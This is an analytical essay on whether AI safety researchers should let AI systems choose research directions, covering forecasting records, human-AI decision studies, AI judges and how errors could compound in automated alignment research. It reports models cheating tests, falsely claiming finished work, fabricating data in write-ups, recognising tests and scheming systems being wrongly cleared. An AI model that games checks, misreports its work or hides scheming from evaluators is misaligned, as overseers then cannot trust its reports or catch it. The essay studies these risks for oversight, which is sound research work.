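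The researcher should set the threshold for a test, or at least agree to it, before seeing any data, because a high pass rate can reflect easy tests. In Kanke's experiment, AI agents had to set a threshold for each small experiment before it ran. On one paper, four of the agents or teams tested nearly the same idea, and AI reviewers read all four results as support for it. Yet only three passed, with thresholds of a 5 percentage point difference, while the fourth had set its threshold at 8 points and failed. Two of OpenAI's models usually required the lower end of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, and passed in 25% of their sound experiments. Two Claude models rarely required this, and passed in 52% of theirs.

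Recording only whether an experiment passed or failed also leaves out much of what it found. The reviewers judged the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds, and inconclusive in a fifth of those that passed. A researcher who drops A after a near miss with a wide margin of error may be abandoning a good direction.

Agents make such tests quick to implement. The median experiment in Kanke's study took 12 minutes. But nobody followed these experiments up with six-month projects, so we can't learn from the study how well a quick test predicts the value of a whole direction.

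### Splitting the time between directions

The researcher could also split their time equally between both directions. If H is worth 25 units, A is worth 27.2 on average. The expected total from splitting is 52.2 units multiplied by the share of its full value that each direction produces in half the time. Splitting beats choosing A alone if that share is above 52%.

Start-up time often pushes it below that. Suppose each direction needs six weeks of preparation before it produces anything, and then progresses steadily. Thirteen weeks on a direction leave only seven productive weeks, compared with 20 in a full six months, so half the effort produces 35% of the value. The split would yield about 18 units, and one person would do better to run a short pilot and then choose.

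Splitting the work suits a group better. If four people work on H and one on A, nobody has to change projects, and after two months the group can compare real results from both. This partly solves the problem that a researcher never learns what the other direction would have produced. The comparison is still imperfect, since the person on A may be unusually good or may have wanted it to fail. The group should also decide in advance what would make it move more people to A. Otherwise the smaller project may stay the same size whatever its results.

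### People and AI deciding together

Many researchers will skip the pilot and talk the choice over with the AI. On average, this kind of joint decision has been disappointing. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks were comparable. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

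The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the human was better, the combination beat both partners by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI again 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

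Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, later repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better partner, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results apply to the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The analysis also relied on AI agents to search for papers and extract the data, with only small human checks.

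These averages don't mean that the researcher should hand over the decision, because experimenters can tell afterwards which partner was better, while the researcher choosing between H and A has to guess. The tasks also had answers that someone could score. But the findings fit the earlier example, in which a researcher with only the two verdicts to go on did best by following the more accurate AI. To do better, the researcher needs more information, such as a pilot result, a fact the AI didn't have, or knowledge of when each of them tends to be right.

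Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work instead of both judging the whole question. This somewhat supports deferring on only part of a decision, such as A's computing costs. But the studies differed in other ways too, so the division of labour may not have caused the improvement.

### Recording one's own choice first

A researcher who writes down their own choice before reading the AI's case keeps the two judgements independent. This is also an example of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick judgement to make the person think.

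*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it failed to recognise the right ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its advice immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

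When the AI was wrong, 49% of people working without it picked the right ingredient to remove, compared with 8% of those who saw its advice and reasons immediately and 27% of those given one of the three forcing methods. Forcing recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Across all questions, however, accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), which suggests that people also rejected more of the good advice. The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing first works better than a pause. People also tended to give lower ratings to the designs that protected them best.

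Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who answered first 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, the group that saw the AI's diagnosis first scored about nine points higher.

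That is consistent with the earlier experiment. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone did at least as well as the physicians who used it, and its advice contained no planted errors, so physicians were likely to score better the more closely they followed it. Choosing first protects people when the advice is wrong but can make them do worse when it is right. A researcher who doesn't know how good the AI is at choosing directions has more reason to want that protection.

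Choosing first could also make people stubborn. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their estimate, their main evidence and their confidence before they see an AI's answer. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or entrench a wrong first estimate. To guard against entrenchment, the researcher can also write down what would change their mind.

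Even if the habit doesn't improve the decision, the note later shows how much the AI changed the researcher's mind and gives the group a human forecast to score against the AI's. The researcher should keep the note where the AI can't read it. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggest that its analysis often followed the physician's anyway.

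### Reasons that are cheap to check

Asking the AI to explain its recommendation may not protect a researcher from its errors. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, the people who did worst when the AI was wrong had been shown an explanation. Some people seem to treat the presence of reasons as a sign of competence and don't examine the reasons themselves.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argued instead that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit of being right, so an explanation should help only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

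For some participants, the screen also highlighted the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The highlighting made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with it. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, because following them took too much work. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. People also checked more when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

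An AI's case for A is usually closer to the written directions in the maze experiments. The researcher has to work through several pages of argument, and there may be no mistake to find, since an argument can be valid at every step and still overrate the problem. The maze experiments were designed so that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, but no one can guarantee this for a research proposal.

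The researcher can still make the AI's mistakes easier to see by asking for the three claims that A depends on most, with the passage or calculation behind each one, rather than a general case for A. If the AI says an earlier study found usable signals in small models, the researcher can open that study at the right page and check within minutes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when a language model listed its sources. But a real source may not support the claim it is cited for, so the passage is more useful than a link.

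The two meta-analyses also differ on explanations. The 2024 one found no significant effect, but the 2026 one found that people improved more over working alone when the AI explained itself. Generative AI may give more useful explanations than older systems did. But explanations could also make people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, which would raise average performance when the AI is the better judge but wouldn't protect people when it is wrong.

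### Keeping a scored record

The researcher can also score the AI's short-term predictions. Before each pilot or experiment, the researcher and the AI should separately write down a probability for the same outcome. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

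Kanke's agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the average pass rate. On average, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low, while the other four models' were too high. A group that knows whether its own AI's forecasts tend to be too low or too high can correct for it.

A record of 20 yes-or-no questions is too short to reliably distinguish an AI that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. Suppose the two rates are equally likely beforehand. Each right answer then multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If the AI gets 14 out of 20 right, exactly 70%, the odds reach only 1.5 to 1. At the same rate, they reach about 9 to 1 after 100 questions and 10 to 1 after 107.

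Showing that the AI is better than the researcher takes longer, because the researcher's own accuracy is also uncertain. If they answer the same questions with independent errors, and are right 60% and 70% of the time, a standard test needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.45 / 0.1² ≈ 350 questions

The 0.45 is the variance of the difference between them on one question, and 0.1 is the gap in accuracy. The other two numbers set a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

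Collecting 107 cases would take more than fifty years at two research directions a year, but only about eight months at three small predictions a week. Large differences take far fewer cases to detect, and about ten questions are enough to tell 60% accuracy from 90%. A short record can therefore show that an AI is far better or far worse than expected at some kind of question, even if it can't detect small differences.

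The group should score predictions about costs, technical feasibility and what other researchers will do separately, because skill at one may not carry over to another. This leaves fewer cases in each category, so it makes sense to start with two or three categories. A new model needs a new record, but the group can reuse the old questions as long as the answers aren't in the model's training data or in any files it can open.

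### A second AI as judge

A second model's agreement adds little if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first, but its disagreement can be more informative. Suppose the second model copies the first one's verdict half the time and otherwise judges independently with 70% accuracy. If it also favours A, the probability that A is better rises only from 0.61 to 0.67. If it favours H, the probability falls to 0.40, the same as if the two models were fully independent, because the second model can disagree only when it judges independently.

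With gains and losses of 10 units, this second opinion is worth about 0.5 units. That is half as much as a fully independent opinion and a quarter as much as the 80%-accurate pilot, but it requires almost no resources.

Kanke's results suggest that the choice of judge matters. An agent's ranking of its own experiments agreed more with rankings by models from the same company, including a fresh copy of its own model, than with rankings by models from other companies. Averaging six models' forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.179, the same as the best single model, but nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best. Judges from different companies still shared some biases, tending to prefer obvious follow-up experiments and whichever experiment came first in the list.

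AI judges may also favour work that AI helped to write. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, collected 70 one-page research proposals from student teams, some of which had worked with AI. Human reviewers gave each group an average of 3.61 out of 5. GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals 3.90 and the others 3.76. The gap was widest in ratings of how broadly an idea would apply, where GPT-4.1 preferred the AI-assisted proposals and the human reviewers slightly preferred the others.

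The evidence for this bias is suggestive but not strong. The two kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so GPT-4.1 may have preferred some of the topics. The difference between its preference and the reviewers' narrowly missed statistical significance when each proposal counted once. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a researcher who asks one AI to compare their own draft of H with another AI's polished case for A should expect some tilt towards A. Having the same model rewrite both proposals in the same format would remove differences in style but not in substance.

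Chen and colleagues also found that an AI judge can give realistic scores and still rank proposals badly. Qwen 2.5 72B's scores were about as close to the human average as a typical reviewer's, but its rankings of proposals on the same question were almost unrelated to the human ones. GPT-4.1 picked the reviewers' favourite for 55% of the questions, compared with 70% for an individual reviewer. The human figure is somewhat inflated because each reviewer's own ranking counted towards the average that defined the favourite. Before relying on an AI judge to choose between H and A, the researcher could have it rank some of the group's finished projects, with the outcomes removed, and see whether it puts the successful ones first.

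A second model can be more useful for finding flaws in the proposals than for choosing between them. A bare verdict that H is better gives the researcher one more opinion to weigh, but if the model's criticism is that A's main dataset contains no examples of deception, they can open the dataset and check.

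## How could mistaken deference compound in AI safety research?

If a researcher follows bad advice about one experiment, another group can usually find the mistake by repeating the experiment. A bad choice of direction is harder to correct because it determines which experiments are there to repeat.

Suppose the researcher's group follows the AI's advice, drops H and spends two years on A. It records the internal activity of small models, writes software to analyse the recordings and hires people skilled at this work. To measure progress, it collects 1,000 honest and deceptive answers and counts how many each new signal classifies correctly. Other groups then use the same 1,000 answers because they are already available, and nobody gathers evidence about H. If the deceptive answers don't resemble the deception a dangerous model would use, every paper reporting a better score can be correct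 while the field gets no closer to catching such a model.

### Each system helps to assess the next

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that mistakes in safety research could build up until a developer releases a dangerous AI in the belief that it is safe. The paper is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They assume that the AI systems doing the research are not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective) and ask what could still go wrong.

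In one possible plan, a first system, Agent 0, helps human researchers study its successor, Agent 1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, using a whole body of research to estimate how likely it is that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer puts Agent 1 to work, and it helps assess Agent 2. Humans hand over more of the research each time. At first they choose the directions and write the assessments, while agents run experiments. Later the agents invent the measures, propose directions and increasingly write the assessments, and humans review the results much as a research funder would.

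The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so that Agent 3 can do the research needed for Agent 4. But each assessment depends on the earlier ones. If the team wrongly clears a scheming Agent 3, that system then helps assess Agent 4.

### Tasks that people judge badly

Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, are crisp, meaning that experts can agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, though people can still judge some of them well. For example, nearly everyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't define what a bus is. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

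They describe two such tasks in detail. The first is deciding what a measurement implies about safety. A developer can't put an AI in a position to cause a disaster to see whether it causes one, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from the results about the real system. The second is combining many uncertain studies that may share the same weaknesses.

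In a footnote, they add steering a body of research, which means deciding which directions are worth pursuing, whether the research is broad enough and how to divide resources. Grant panels and conference committees find this hard, but much of their disagreement looks like noise, which averages out over many reviewers. Averaging doesn't remove a systematic flaw, such as specialists' tendency to overrate mathematically complex methods.

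Systematic flaws also matter for training. If people reward an AI for research they judge to be good, it learns to repeat the mistakes they approve of. The same people, or others with the same blind spots, then review its work.

### Are an AI's errors harder to find?

Human research has these faults too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that 19th-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, without evidence for it. But they claim that errors in AI-generated research are likely to be harder to find, and they give five reasons.

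Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will mostly be ones that people miss. Suppose a body of work contains 100 errors, and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training removes 70 of those 80 but none of the 20 that reviewers miss. Reviewers now catch 10 of the remaining 30 errors, so their catch rate has fallen from 80% to 33%, but the same 20 errors get past them as before. Training would make the reviewed work worse only if it also created new hidden errors, perhaps by rewarding work that merely looks right. Bowkis and colleagues think this training pressure could make errors harder to spot over time.

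AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test infer that it is being tested. The file is easy to rename, but a reviewer might never think to check its name.

There are three remaining reasons. Agents share training data and often the same underlying model, so their mistakes are more alike. They also produce more work than people can review carefully. Finally, the safety of a very advanced AI may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

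In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a topic, access to the literature and an instruction to make progress. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and proofs that the researchers estimate would take months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so a large volume of AI research needn't be full of mistakes. But a group in their position must either wait for the review or rely on unchecked work.

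Most of the comparison with human research rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models misreport their work. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of cases. They acknowledge that many such errors are easy to catch at present. They don't cite an experiment in which reviewers checked comparable human and AI research and missed more of the AI's errors.

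AI research may be easier to check than human research in one respect, because agents can automatically keep a complete log of what they tried, which human researchers rarely do. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two systems that carry out research and write it up. Both sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the data they were given, without mentioning it in the paper. Both also favoured experiments that had scored well on the final test data, which inflates results. An automated auditor that saw only the paper was right about such flaws 51% of the time, no better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time.

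### Ten choices in a row

Suppose a research programme makes ten successive choices, each with a 5% chance of a serious error. If review catches 80% of errors, each choice has a 1% chance of leaving an uncaught error. The chance that none of the ten choices leaves one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If review catches only 20%, that chance falls to 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%.

No one has measured these rates for choices of direction, but *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested how well AI reviewers find mistakes in finished papers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI reviewers, some of them the same model with different settings. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The table shows what these catch rates would imply for the ten choices.

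| Share of errors caught | Chance that no error survives ten choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 30% (Litvak's worst reviewer) | 70% |
| 71% (Litvak's best reviewer) | 86% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 93% (all of Litvak's reviewers together) | 97% |

The choice of reviewer can matter even more. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on astrophysics and machine-learning papers with planted errors. The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of even the subtle errors, while the weakest found fewer than 5% of all errors.

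One could reply to Bowkis and colleagues that AI also makes checking easier, so a lab could spend much of its extra labour on review. Litvak's results support this, since pooling 11 systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, up from 71. But running the same model three times found nothing new, so the gain came from using different systems. Those systems also tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, an error would have had roughly a 1 in 6,500 chance of escaping all 11, but seven of the 100 did.

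In all seven cases, Litvak had removed information instead of inserting a mistake. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A neglected research direction is also an omission, because a paper about A can be flawless without mentioning that H would have been the better choice. The comparison is loose, but it suggests reviewers who check papers one at a time may miss what a whole field has left out.

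More checking also creates more work, because someone has to check the reviewers' comments. The 11 reviewers made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. If people check the comments, they become the bottleneck again, and they may have lost some of their skill by then. If AI systems do it, their blind spots can affect both the reviews and the checks on those reviews.

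The table assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated. If one mistake caused all of them and review caught 80% of errors, the chance of getting through ten choices without an error would be 99% instead of 90%. But in the other 1% of cases, all ten choices would be wrong.

### Do later experiments expose the mistakes?

The model of ten choices also leaves out the main way science corrects itself, which is that later work exposes earlier errors. Physicists gave up the aether after experiments failed to detect it and Einstein's special relativity offered a better theory. Suppose review catches only 20% of errors, but each later step exposes half of those still hidden. The chance that no error remains after the tenth step then rises from 66% to 92%, slightly better than with the stronger review and no later correction.

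This is a good reason to expect most mistaken directions in safety research to do limited harm. If A's signals don't work in larger models, someone will probably find out by trying them there. Mistakes that only a dangerous system would reveal are a harder case. There is still a 34% chance that an error gets past review at some point in the ten steps, and if a developer acts on it before anyone notices, correction may come too late.

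In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) explains why this problem is worse for safety than for other AI research. A company that wants an AI to make money can score it on a simulated investment account, then on a real one, then on the value of a whole business. Each test is closer to the company's aim and riskier than the last, but the company can usually survive a failure. Safety researchers can test weaker models, but they can't release a misaligned superintelligence, watch what happens and then correct it.

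One reader replied to Griffin that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, so each model is close to the last. That should make tests on Agent 3 more informative about Agent 4. But a small step can still give a model an important new ability, such as telling that it is being tested. Other researchers think the problem covers only part of the field. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that much safety work resembles normal empirical science, which people have a good record of evaluating. In a forum discussion of Bowkis and colleagues' paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, an engineer who tests robots and vehicles says developers can list the situations that matter and measure how many they have tested. The engineer accepts that this doesn't show whether a test is relevant to alignment, or how to combine evidence from studies that may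 fail together.

So whether errors would compound depends largely on how many of the important ones can come to light safely. Nobody has measured that share.

### Ten studies and one assumption

Even if every study is sound on its own, researchers can go wrong when they combine the results. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the team runs ten studies of it. Each has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the system is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the studies are independent, each favourable result triples the odds that the system is safe. Ten favourable results bring the odds to 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1, so the risk that the system is unsafe is about 0.002%.

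Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, every study comes out favourable whether or not the system is safe. The probability of ten favourable results is then

if safe: 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.414

if unsafe: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.100

The risk that the system is unsafe is 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.414), or about 19%. This is about 11,000 times the risk if the studies were independent, even though the results are identical.

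| Number of studies, all favourable | Risk if independent | Risk with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 19% |
| 20 | Below 0.0001% | 32% |

With the shared assumption, the risk falls at first but rises after the fourth favourable study. Even a safe system should get some unfavourable results, so a long unbroken run of favourable ones suggests that the studies can't produce any other result. If only nine of the ten were favourable, the assumption would have to be true, and the risk would be only about 0.04%. In practice, a false assumption would seldom guarantee a favourable result in every study, so one unfavourable result would be less reassuring. But a team with ten favourable results should check that its studies can produce an unfavourable one, for instance by running them on a model that it has deliberately trained to misbehave.

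Bowkis and colleagues use a similar example, in which ten papers all assume that a particular theory of why AI assistants behave like humans is correct. A more familiar assumption is that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Honesty tests, simulated emergencies and attempts to provoke bad behaviour could therefore all look reassuring only because the model recognised that it was being tested. A participant in the forum discussion compares the problem to the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had used data from a period in which house prices only rose to estimate how mortgage losses would move together, so financial models that each seemed correct were all wrong when prices fell.

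Another participant doubts that people would become so overconfident. They would know that some AI-generated research was bad and give all of it less weight, so the main harm would be slow progress. People may well react this way, but giving each study less weight is not enough. Suppose a reader treats each favourable result as only 1.5 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, instead of three times. Ten such results still bring the estimated risk down to 1.7%, when the true figure is 19%. To arrive at 19%, the reader would have to use a ratio of about 1.15, which treats each study as almost worthless. It is better to estimate the chance that the shared assumption is false and let that limit how much confidence the studies can provide together.

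The model also shows where extra research labour would help most. Ten more favourable studies with the same assumption would raise the risk to 32%. Research that cut the chance of a false assumption from 10% to 1% would lower the risk to 2.7%. If five of the original ten studies rested on one assumption and five on another, each with its own 10% chance of being false, the risk would be 2.6%. These figures depend on knowing what the studies share, which is often difficult. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some links between studies will be unknown, and that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two seem related.

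Flawed measures can spread in the same way. In Anthropic's April 2026 study, AI agents tried to maximise the "performance gap recovered", a measure people introduced in 2023. Bowkis and colleagues expect flaws to be harder to spot if agents start to design the measures themselves. Every project that used such a measure would inherit its flaws.

Since developers may not be able to learn from a catastrophic mistake, Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these tasks well the first time. They see two ways to train them. The first is to train agents on tasks that people can score, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing a test that would expose a dishonest model. But nobody can confirm that it has without a way to judge the test design. The second is to break a hard judgement into parts that people can assess, for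 example by having two AI systems debate it. Some parts will still be hard to judge, and existing methods can't reliably recombine estimates that depend on one another.

### When many researchers ask the same adviser

Research groups could also share assumptions because they ask similar models what to study. Suppose ten groups can pursue different directions, each with an independent 20% chance of producing a vital safety tool. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. An AI then identifies another direction with a 40% chance. Any group that switches to it doubles its own chance of success, and if just one group switches, the field's chance rises to 92%. But if all ten switch, and ten groups pursuing the same direction are no more likely to succeed than one, the field's chance falls to 40%.

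The effect also changes what a single researcher should do. In the earlier estimate, A was worth 3.2 and H 0.8, partly because other groups would produce 30% of A's benefit anyway and 70% of H's. If many groups ask similar models and move from H to A, those shares could be reversed, and A would then be worth 0.8 and H 3.2. A researcher who receives a recommendation for A should therefore consider who else is likely to have received it.

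Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated this kind of convergence in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. In their model, 100 teams each make 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to approach a problem, and the best choice for one decision depends on other decisions. Teams can experiment, copy a successful neighbour or ask an AI about ten of the decisions. The AI always recommends what the most successful team is doing at the time.

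This advice reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average. Teams often made early gains, then settled too soon on a mediocre solution. When the AI's ten decisions were largely independent of the other ten, moderate use of the AI still improved the final result. When they were closely linked, the advice made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm. Teams with broad expertise had more to lose because they would have found good approaches by themselves. Advice tailored to each team's other decisions worked under a wider range of conditions. These results come from a simulation, which can show how narrowing might happen but can't measure how often it happens in practice.

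Some evidence on real ideas also suggests that using AI can reduce variety. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a reanalysis of an experiment on inventing toys, in which only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the human ones. It also cites a study of 52,000 chess players, in which AI feedback improved individual play but led players towards the same openings. Asking several models may not restore the variety. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), human researchers' pooled predictions of simple effects on one task were more accurate than those of a group of language models, possibly because the models had learned from much of the same material, so each extra model added less than an extra person did.

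The largest study of scientific topics, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), examined 41.3 million natural-science papers, of which about 311,000 used AI. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others, and papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with one another. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, so they had little reason to limit their use of it. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found a similar pattern. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among AI papers than among other papers.

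Neither result shows that deference to AI narrowed science. Hao and colleagues' data mostly predate language models and come from a time when scientists used AI chiefly to analyse data, not to choose problems. They found that AI work was concentrated in areas with plentiful data, and they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. AI papers can also cluster in a few topics without reducing work in the rest of a field.

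A study of whole fields found much less change. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) used 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025 to measure how much papers differed in their words and technical terms. Variety stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began long before ChatGPT and appears to have slowed slightly since 2021. In the health and life sciences, variety seemed to drop sharply after 2022, but most of the drop disappeared when the researchers removed 105 standard phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles.

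This is good evidence that language models had not caused a large, general narrowing by 2025, but weaker evidence about the future, because few researchers were then letting AI agents propose their research. The measure could also miss a change that matters for safety, because the vocabulary of computer science as a whole would hardly change if most groups working on deception moved from H to A.

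More capable systems might also avoid the problem by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods, as *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) suggests. Anthropic's April study offers some support, since its agents did better when people gave each a different starting direction. But a developer can vary its own agents' directions much more easily than it can coordinate separate groups that each ask for the single best option.

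## What would justify letting AI choose the direction of safety research?

Mistaken choices of direction could build up in safety research until a developer relies on them. Still, several safety researchers expect that developers will one day have to let AI choose, because people will be too slow or will choose worse. They disagree about what a developer should know first. All of their proposals fail if the AI is deceiving the people who rely on it, because good test results would then be no reason to trust it with anything else.

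### Faster research without deference

An AI can greatly speed up safety research without choosing its direction. In the discussion below Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that AI systems that could finish week-long machine-learning tasks alone, but had no interesting ideas, might make safety work 5 to 10 times faster if they were cheap and quick enough. Deference requires more, because the AI has to be at least as good as the people it replaces.

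If AI does a share *f* of the work *k* times faster, and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI does 90% of the work 50 times faster, research speeds up about 8.5 times. If it does only 70%, research speeds up 3.2 times, and even infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 3.3. Another participant in the discussion doubts Greenblatt's estimate for this reason. They think real progress on alignment requires a deep understanding of intelligence, and that week-long machine-learning tasks probably won't make up over 90% of the work needed to get it.

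Whoever is right, our researcher could get most of this speedup while still choosing between H and A. The pressure to let the AI choose comes later, when choosing takes up most of the time the research still requires.

### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some work, they can check whether a number improves. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people rely on experiments and mathematical proofs, and they have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, neither is available when people have to judge the work, so they can only think and argue about it, and their record is much weaker. Einstein's theory of relativity isn't conceptual in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

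Testing whether A's signals identify deceptive answers is normal science. Deciding whether A matters more than H is mostly conceptual work, as is developing an overall strategy or assessing many of the arguments about how AI could become dangerous.

Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that people can check, then using the automated researchers to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, a developer could leave recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory would then try to reproduce those results with the AI's help. If they succeeded, their way of working with the AI would have led them to correct answers that they couldn't have judged alone. Researchers could also hide subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find the ones they had missed.

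Those experiments test whether people can judge an AI's output, but others would test how far to trust the AI itself. Suppose people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. The result is some evidence of how it will do at level 3.

This is a sensible order of work, and it doesn't require anyone to trust an AI's research taste at the start. Its weak point is the step from string theory to strategy. String theorists largely agree on which recent results are correct, but safety researchers don't agree on which directions are best, so a method of checking could pass the test in string theory and still fail on the choice between H and A. Carlsmith accepts that such experiments are harder to run in conceptual fields, but points out that philosophers often agree on whether an argument is good even when they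 disagree about the larger question.

In a reply to a comment on the essay, Carlsmith adds that companies will have commercial reasons to make AI good at conceptual thinking, because ordinary science needs it. This incentive should help with ideas that an experiment can soon test, but it gives companies less reason to improve an AI's judgement of what will matter in five years.

The goal of this plan is an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Even then, people would not have to hand over the decisions. They could let the AI work without waiting for approval, review its work, and step in when they find a problem.

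So far, the evidence supports only the first stage. Anthropic tested its agents on correcting known kinds of misbehaviour partly because benchmarks could measure success, but Bowkis and colleagues consider steering a body of research hard to supervise.

### Training an AI to form better beliefs

Clymer proposes that people judge how an AI reaches its conclusions, so they don't need to know the right conclusion in advance. Developers would give AI agents research questions and score how well the agents respond to evidence and whether they notice the important uncertainties. The graders should have no strong opinions about the answers, because they are then less likely to reward an agent just for agreeing with them. For example, "How will student loan policies affect university enrolment?" is a better training question than "Should guns be legal?"

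The developer would train several agents under slightly different conditions and have them debate. It could then ask them whether to release a new model, and get an answer based on the equivalent of many months of human research.

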